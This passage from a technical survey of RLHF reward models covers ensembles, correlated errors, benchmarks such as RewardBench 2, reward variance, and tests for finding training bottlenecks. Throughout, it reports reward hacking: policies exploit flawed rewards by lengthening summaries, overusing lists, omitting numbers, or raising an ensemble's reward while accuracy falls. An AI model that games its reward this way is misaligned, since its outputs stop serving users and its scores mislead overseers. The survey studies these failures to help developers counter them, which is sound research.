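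Combining scores is also difficult because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If one ensemble member added 10 to every score for a prompt, it would never give the lowest score and so would never affect the result of the worst-case rule. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small loss term that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero.

### Why members make the same mistakes

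Models with the same base start from the same features, so they tend to fill gaps in the labels the same way. In the earlier example with correctness and length, five models that start from zero would agree exactly, whatever the order of the data, and all would overrate the long, less correct answer.

Separate pretraining helps, but the ensemble members still learn from similar text and the same labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found several faults that every member shared. In the chatbot data, about 8% of answers used a list format, and lists were no more common among preferred answers than rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers used lists. Summaries doubled in length, although annotators had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward instead measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers,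 which made false statements easier to avoid.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much shared errors reduce the value of an ensemble. If $J$ members have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error in their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

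where $J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent models that would do equally well. At a correlation of 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under two. Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the ensemble's average score can overstate the quality of the output that best-of-n picks, at $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n / J_{\text{eff}}}$ on average, leaving aside any constant error for the prompt. For five members with $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$:

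| Correlation of errors | Effective members | Expected disagreement (variance) | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.40 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 3.6 |

Disagreement is lowest in the row with the greatest risk, so a developer who monitored only disagreement would mistake the least protective ensemble for the safest.

No analysis of the members' scores can solve this problem. If every member overrates confident answers by 1 point, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were 1 point better. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence of quality, but any noise in that evidence affects every member's measured error equally, so it looks like a fault they all share. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact answer checker and a judge from another model family.

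Adding reward models to an ensemble removes only their independent errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one its members' average reward would produce, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of members. Any bias in that average remains in the policy, and weakening the KL penalty amplifies it.

Mixing model families may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics, with a reward that averaged the judgements of Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The Qwen judge was the policy itself, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit.

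Much of the other recent work reduces the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear reward heads on one shared network and got about the same gold reward as with three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other options, such as averaging the weights of several reward models into one. It cites a comparison in which members with their own small sets of trainable weights inside the network were harder to exploit than members that differed only in their linear heads. Sharing more of the network saves compute but limits how much the members' scores can differ. If three heads do as well as three separate models, those models probably weren't very diverse.

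### Choosing comparisons by disagreement

Developers can also improve the reward by using the ensemble's disagreement to choose which outputs people compare next. Li and Yan (2025) argue in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the comparisons should target the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Uncertainty about which of two terrible answers is worse, for example, hardly matters. Their guarantee applies to a simplified problem with a fixed set of options, but it avoids the exponential factor that weakened the guarantee for value-incentivised exploration.

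*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the strongest experimental result so far. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy, updating the policy and reward model after every 64 comparisons. An ensemble of reward heads estimated how uncertain the reward was and guided the choice of responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. The team extrapolates to a thousandfold reduction in labels at a million labels.

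The ordinary system drew all its responses from the initial policy, so part of the tenfold saving comes from fresh samples rather than from the ensemble. The new system also added a small positive constant to the training signal, and performance eventually collapsed without it. A larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided the labels and also judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would agree. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier evidence against the ensemble's usefulness, a 2022 study of language-model rewards in which comparisons chosen by ensemble disagreement worked no better than random ones, possibly because the members shared a pretrained base.

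A tenfold saving in comparisons is also less surprising because the ceiling rises slowly with more data. Under the idealised law, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises it by only 11%. A method that raises the ceiling by 11% with the same 20,000 comparisons will therefore match one that uses 200,000.

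## Finding the bottleneck and dividing a budget

When a policy performs worse than hoped, a team can pay for a larger reward model, more labels, better labels, labels on new kinds of output, or a different base model. Each remedy addresses one cause and may do little about the others, so it makes sense to spend first on finding the cause. The standard measurements of reward models only partly reveal it.

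### What the benchmarks measure

Held-out accuracy is how often the reward model gives the annotators' choice the higher score on pairs kept out of training. Strong reward models now exceed 90% accuracy on RewardBench's public pairs, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of 1,865 prompts. Real users wrote about 70% of them, and none of those had been public before. Most of the prompts fall into five categories: factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as answering without the letter u), mathematics, safety, and staying on topic. For each of these prompts, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and it gets credit only if the good one scores highest, so guessing gives 25%.

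The sixth category, ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between right and wrong answers than among the right answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six category scores, so the 102 prompts on ties count as much as the 495 on staying on topic.

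Accuracy on this test looks low next to pairwise accuracy. A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly will pick the best of four answers only about 61% of the time if its scores contain independent, normally distributed errors.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to its performance in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter policy on seven standard tests, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. The average quality of a model's picks correlated at 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score.

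The score was a much rougher guide to results in PPO, which Malik and colleagues ran with 17 reward models. Very low scores did predict poor policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 could raise the policy's average from 54.1 to roughly 60. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They were built on a different base model from the policy's or trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a top-ranked reward model rather than downloading the model itself.

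Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much of the possible improvement a policy keeps when it is optimised against an imperfect reward. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine, giving 90 pairings. For each pairing, they calculated the gold reward gained by optimising the proxy as a fraction of that gained by optimising the gold model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this fraction was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. All ten models shared a base and differed only in their labels, which made the fraction easier to predict from accuracy than it would be among reward models from different developers.

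Wen and colleagues also work out what accuracy would imply if the learned score were the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. They solve their equations numerically, but the answer has a simple form. With pairwise accuracy $a$, each point of learned score is worth on average

$$\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

points of true reward. That is 0.35 at 70% accuracy, 0.5 at 75% and 0.9 at 90%. Real pairings strayed from this curve. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell however hard they optimised, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

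*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the most realistic test, which used human votes. The researchers had nine reward models each label answers from Llama 3.1 8B to the same 8,000 prompts, and trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with DPO. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes. Ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216. The original Llama scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters, came last. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from the InternLM2 family produced a better policy than the 20-billion-parameter model from the same family (1204 against 1173).

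Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with these ratings, while accuracy on a separate set of Arena votes had a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's accuracy in its weakest areas instead of its average accuracy raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. But with nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many measures before finding the best ones. The votes in the benchmark also came from the same website as the votes in the final test.

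Accuracy is therefore most useful for rejecting bad reward models. It is much less useful for choosing among good ones. The judge that trained a worse policy after becoming more accurate is one example, and the highly accurate robot rewards are another.

### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be a poor choice for policy training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, which is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs for a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two of those outputs:

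$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a policy gives a good answer about half the time, a fair answer about half the time, and a terrible answer almost never. Two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | Share of outputs | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | about 50% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Fair | about 50% | 0 | 0 |
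| Terrible | almost never | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, while Model 2 wrongly puts the terrible answer above the fair one. But Model 1 uses most of its range on an answer the policy never gives, so its reward variance is 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for Model 2. Raising the good answer's probability from 50% to 90% takes ten times as long with Model 1 if training follows the exact gradient in small steps, with no KL penalty and a separate adjustable weight for each answer.

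With a KL penalty, the difference remains even in the optimal policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, that policy chooses the good answer over the fair one 73% of the time under Model 1 and almost always under Model 2. Best-of-n is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls a hundredfold, this minimum time rises by a factor of 4.6. The example above shows that the real delay can be longer.

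In their main experiment, a larger reward model served as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on the same prompts, using answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, answers sampled from the policy, or a mixture. A sixth was the gold reward itself with its gaps compressed and its ranking left intact. Four of the six show the pattern:

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset's answers |
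|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| All pairs from the dataset | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of policy training, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, since there were only six models and one was designed to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy. Accuracy mattered more with longer training, because the gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could then start to fall.

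Variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, no reward model was best for all of them. Training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own reward the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise correspondingly.

Some training algorithms divide each score by the standard deviation of the scores for the same prompt, which scales small gaps between scores up to a standard size but also magnifies noise. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dropped this division when they trained a search agent on noisy judgements, as described in *Rufus-Air*, an account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model. The agent's success rate on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8% without the division and from 49.7 to 58.7%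 with it.

### Testing capacity and the number of labels

Before testing the reward model, a team should check whether the learned reward rose during policy training. If it barely moved, the likely cause is low reward variance or the training algorithm. If it rose but people don't like the outputs better, the problem is the reward, and five tests can help find the cause.

Training a larger model from the same family on the same labels tests whether capacity is the bottleneck. A clear improvement on held-out pairs suggests that the smaller model couldn't represent something the raters preferred, or lacked the knowledge to recognise it. But if the two models disagree on 15% of 2,000 test pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.9 points, so a 1-point gain could well be chance.

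A larger model can also get better at predicting labels that are wrong. Hou, Du and colleagues (*Does RLHF Scale?*, 2024) trained policies with reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. The larger reward model produced better results on reasoning, but the smaller one produced clearly better results on AlignBench, a test of general chat. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model had fitted noise in the preference labels.

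Training the same model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data, and testing each version on the same held-out pairs, shows whether more labels would help. The gain from the last doubling is a reasonable, slightly optimistic forecast of the gain from the next. The smaller sets are best made by leaving out whole prompts. Comparing these results with a second series of runs, which keeps every prompt but uses fewer answers per prompt, shows whether new prompts or new answers would help more.

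Plotting the loss as well as accuracy is useful because score gaps can keep improving after the ranking has settled. A flat curve can have several causes, including a model that is too small and test labels that are too noisy to show improvement. Rising accuracy can also mislead if the model is only getting better at predicting a bias that annotators share. The attainable gain in reward may also grow more slowly than accuracy, given the earlier result that it rises roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

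### Testing the labels

The third test is to have a second person label a sample of the pairs. How often the two agree constrains how accurate any reward model can appear to be, but a model can still score above the agreement rate. It can average out the mistakes of many annotators and so predict a label better than a second annotator would.

Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first output of a pair. Two annotators agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and the best possible guess matches one annotator's label with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Averaging over all pairs, if the agreement rate is $a$, then

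$$a \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

The lower limit applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper limit applies if every pair is equally contested. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the ceiling was somewhere between 73 and 84%. Its reward models predicted 72.4% of labels, so they could have been within a point of the ceiling or more than 11 points below it. Labelling a few hundred pairs at least five times each would narrow the range by showing whether the disagreements are concentrated on a few pairs.

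If held-out accuracy is close to the ceiling, a larger model or more labels of the same kind won't raise it much, but clearer instructions or better-equipped annotators might. Agreement between annotators can't reveal a bias they share, so specialists with time and search tools should recheck at least 100 of the pairs. The team should then check whether the labels the specialists overturn lean in one direction.

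### Testing coverage and the base model

To test coverage, a team can pair each output from the optimised policy with a reference policy output for the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and compare their choices with the reward model's predictions. If the reward model predicts that people will prefer the optimised policy's outputs 80% of the time, but they do so only 55% of the time, most of the apparent improvement is an error in the reward.

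The average prediction is a safer measure here than accuracy. Two outputs from similar policies are often close in quality, so accuracy will fall on them even if the reward model hasn't got worse. Having two people label each pair helps to distinguish close pairs from a worse reward model, because people also agree less when the pairs are close. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own outputs. Test answers from the policy's starting model made accuracy a slightly better predictor for PPO than the original RewardBench answers did, but a worse one for best-of-n. However, those answers were generated before optimisation, so they wouldn't have included the outputs that exploit the reward model.

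Results should also be split by prompt type, given the finding that weak areas matter most. A large error on only one type suggests that the labelled prompts include too few of that type.

The last test, for inductive bias, compares two reward models that start from different base models and are trained on the same labels. The two should have similar held-out accuracy, and both rank the same set of the policy's outputs. If their rankings disagree much more than those of two models trained from the same base with different random seeds, the labels don't determine how to rank those outputs, and the ranking depends on the base model. People can then label some of the outputs on which the two models differ most. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the two models may share faults.

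The policy has been optimised only against the first reward model, and it now produces outputs which that model overrates. The second model will therefore tend to look better on those outputs, even if it has just as many faults elsewhere. A fair comparison needs a short policy run against each reward model, with fresh human labels on the outputs of both runs. Benchmark scores of the resulting policies are not enough, because a mismatch between the base models of the policy and the reward model can itself hurt PPO.

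Three of these tests need only computing time, and the other two need about 1,000 labels between them. A team can reuse the fresh labels on the optimised outputs to test the larger model and the versions trained on less data. The same caution applies to models the policy hasn't yet been optimised against.

### Prompts, answers and model size

If the tests show that more data would help, adding new prompts usually helps more than collecting more answers to old ones. Hou and colleagues tested this on 11,000 mathematics questions. They trained some reward models on all the questions with 5, 10, 20 or 40 solutions each, and others on a growing share of the questions with 40 solutions each. For example, a dataset of 55,000 solutions could have five for each of the 11,000 questions or 40 for each of 1,375 questions. At any given dataset size, having more questions produced a better reward model,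 and the advantage was larger when the model had to choose among 64 answers than among 4.

The labels recorded whether a solution reached the right answer, so this is indirect evidence about human preferences. A new question may also cost more than a new solution. Still, the result fits the coverage explanation, since the fortieth solution to a question probably adds little to the first 39.

The best split is different for a test set. Wen and colleagues found that, for the same total number of answers, test sets with more answers per prompt generally predicted policy quality better than those with more prompts. When they instead fixed the number of human comparisons, extra answers per prompt improved predictions for best-of-n but made little difference for PPO.

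Hou and colleagues also compared ways of spending compute on policy training. These are average scores on five tests, mostly of reasoning, for a 9-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO. Its average was 50.7 before training:

| Reward model | 4 answers sampled per prompt | 16 answers sampled per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

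Enlarging the reward model raised the average by more than sampling four times as many answers, and doing both added almost nothing more. Adding prompts for policy training helped only at first. With a pool of over 200,000, the learned reward kept rising, but performance on reasoning tests soon levelled off. Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, reasoning scores improved by 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy and by 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter one. These experiments date from 2024 and the differences are small, so the order of the options is more useful than the numbers.

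More recent work mostly favours choosing data carefully over collecting more of it. The clearest case is the Skywork ablation, in which adding 12 million unfiltered pairs brought no improvement. *Nemotron-Cascade* compared two reward models, one trained from an ordinary 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the other from WorldPM, a version of the same model that had already trained on 15 million preference pairs. The WorldPM version was ahead early on, but the ordinary one finished slightly higher on RewardBench, at 95.2 against 94.1. For a team with a good dataset of its own, the 15 million pairs seem to do little more than save some training time.

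Variety in preference data seems to help. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public preference datasets. One was better for safety and staying on topic and the other for factual accuracy, and combining them beat using either alone for every base model they tried. In mathematics, the base model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model outscored ones built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

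Razin and colleagues' experiment suggests that it also helps to mix on-policy data with other data. Taking all the pairs from the policy lowered accuracy on the dataset's answers by 13 points, compared with taking none. Taking 75% from the policy lowered it by only 3 points and kept nearly all of the benefit.

### Two recent recipes

Nemotron-Cascade, NVIDIA's family of 8- and 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, used only 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 came from the human-labelled HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, after the team removed pairs that annotators rated as equal. Most of the rest were hard negatives, bad answers that are difficult to recognise as bad.

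To make each pair, the team had a language model rewrite a prompt so that it was slightly off topic, then had the stronger of two models answer the rewritten version, which produced a fluent answer to the wrong question. They paired it with the weaker model's answer to the original prompt and marked the weaker model's answer as better. In ordinary synthetic data the stronger model's answer is usually marked as better, so a reward model can do well by recognising its style, but that shortcut fails on these pairs. Directly asking strong models to write subtly wrong answers did not work.

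The team put its computing budget into a 72-billion-parameter reward model and used it selectively. Prompts unlike those in the preference data often made policy training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team took its training prompts from the preference dataset. The team also left out mathematics, because including it had lowered scores on a mathematics competition by 2%. An earlier policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model had needed stabilising measures, which extended its stable training from 350 steps to 950.

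However, scores on IFEval, which tests exact compliance with instructions, fell during this stage. The researchers attribute the drop to a conflict between giving answers people like and following strict constraints, and they reversed it with a later stage that checked the constraints automatically.

The Rufus-Air team spent nothing on new labels or on training a reward model. It started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and left RLHF until last, after seven other training stages, because a learned reward is easier to exploit than an automatic check. For the reward it used a public 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The main decision left was which prompts to use, and the team scored the existing answers in three public datasets to compare them:

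| Prompt set | Usable pairs | Average score, preferred answer | Average score, rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.1 | 12.1 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.2 | −8.4 |

When Chang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3's prompts, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse, even though HelpSteer3 has the widest gap between preferred and rejected answers. They concluded that the reward model couldn't consistently score answers to these more complicated prompts. They had the same trouble with prompts that involved detailed instructions or tool use. The public answers in a dataset can differ in obvious ways that a policy's own answers don't, so a wide gap between the public answers is a poor guide to the gap between the policy's answers.

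Testing this reward model on RewardBench 2 would have given some warning, since it averages 78.4 overall but scores only 50.0 on precise instructions, compared with 25 for guessing.

The team settled on the HH-RLHF prompts, after removing empty and defective examples that had damaged coding and instruction following in an earlier run. Training used only the prompts, so HH-RLHF's noisy labels didn't matter. On Arena-Hard v2, where another language model judges the answers, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Performance on the other tests the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. The reward model and the policy came from different model families, so a mismatch between the two, which hurt PPO in Malik and colleagues' experiments, isn't always a serious problem.

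Both teams limited policy training to prompts that their reward model could score. This costs much less than extending the reward model to every kind of prompt, and it works if another source of reward, such as an automatic checker, can score the prompts left out. However, the evidence comes from engineering reports, and Chang and colleagues give no figures for the prompt sets they rejected.

### An illustration

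The following project and all its numbers are invented. A company is training an assistant for customer service. It has 20,000 labelled pairs, a 4-billion-parameter reward model with 70% held-out accuracy, and $50,000 to spend, and each new label costs $2. Policy training raised the learned reward a great deal, but customers seem no happier. The team runs the five tests:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
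| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | Held-out accuracy rises from 70.0 to 70.8% |
| Labels increased from 10,000 to 20,000 | Held-out accuracy rose from 69.0 to 70.0% |
| Second label on 500 old pairs | Annotators agree on 75%, so the ceiling is between 75 and 85% |
| 500 new pairs, optimised policy against reference policy | Reward model predicts 80% preference for the optimised policy, people show 52% |
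| Reward model from a different base | Held-out accuracy is also 70%, but accuracy on the 500 new pairs is 63%, against 55% for the original |

The larger model's gain could be due to chance. Doubling the labels again would cost $40,000 and probably add less than a point. Noisy labels aren't holding accuracy at 70%, because that is still below the ceiling set by label noise. When a specialist rechecks 100 old pairs, the mistakes don't favour long or short answers. The largest discrepancy by far is on the optimised policy's outputs.

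Switching to the different base model would replace one set of errors with another. The second model is 8 points more accurate on the new pairs, but the team had optimised the policy against the original model, not the second. The team then runs a short round of policy training against the second model and collects 500 more labels. The second model predicts that people will prefer the resulting policy's outputs 78% of the time, but they prefer them 54% of the time.

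The team then splits the first 500 new pairs by topic. The original reward model is right on 60% of pairs for most topics but only 40% of pairs about cancelling a contract. Cancellations make up a quarter of what customers ask but only 2% of the labelled prompts. So the labels lack the new kinds of output and include too few prompts about cancellations.

With $45,000 left after testing, the team spends $12,000 on 6,000 comparisons between the optimised policy's outputs and the reference policy's, half of them on cancellations. It adds these to the old pairs, retrains the reward model and the policy, and spends $1,000 to repeat the coverage test. The reward model had overstated the preference for the optimised policy by 1.3 in log-odds. If the overstatement is now below 0.65, the team will pay for two more rounds at $13,000 each and keep the last $6,000 for a trial with customers. If it isn't,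 the team will keep the remaining $32,000 for now and repeat the capacity and relabelling tests on the new pairs, because labels on these outputs should have corrected the scores if coverage had been the main problem.
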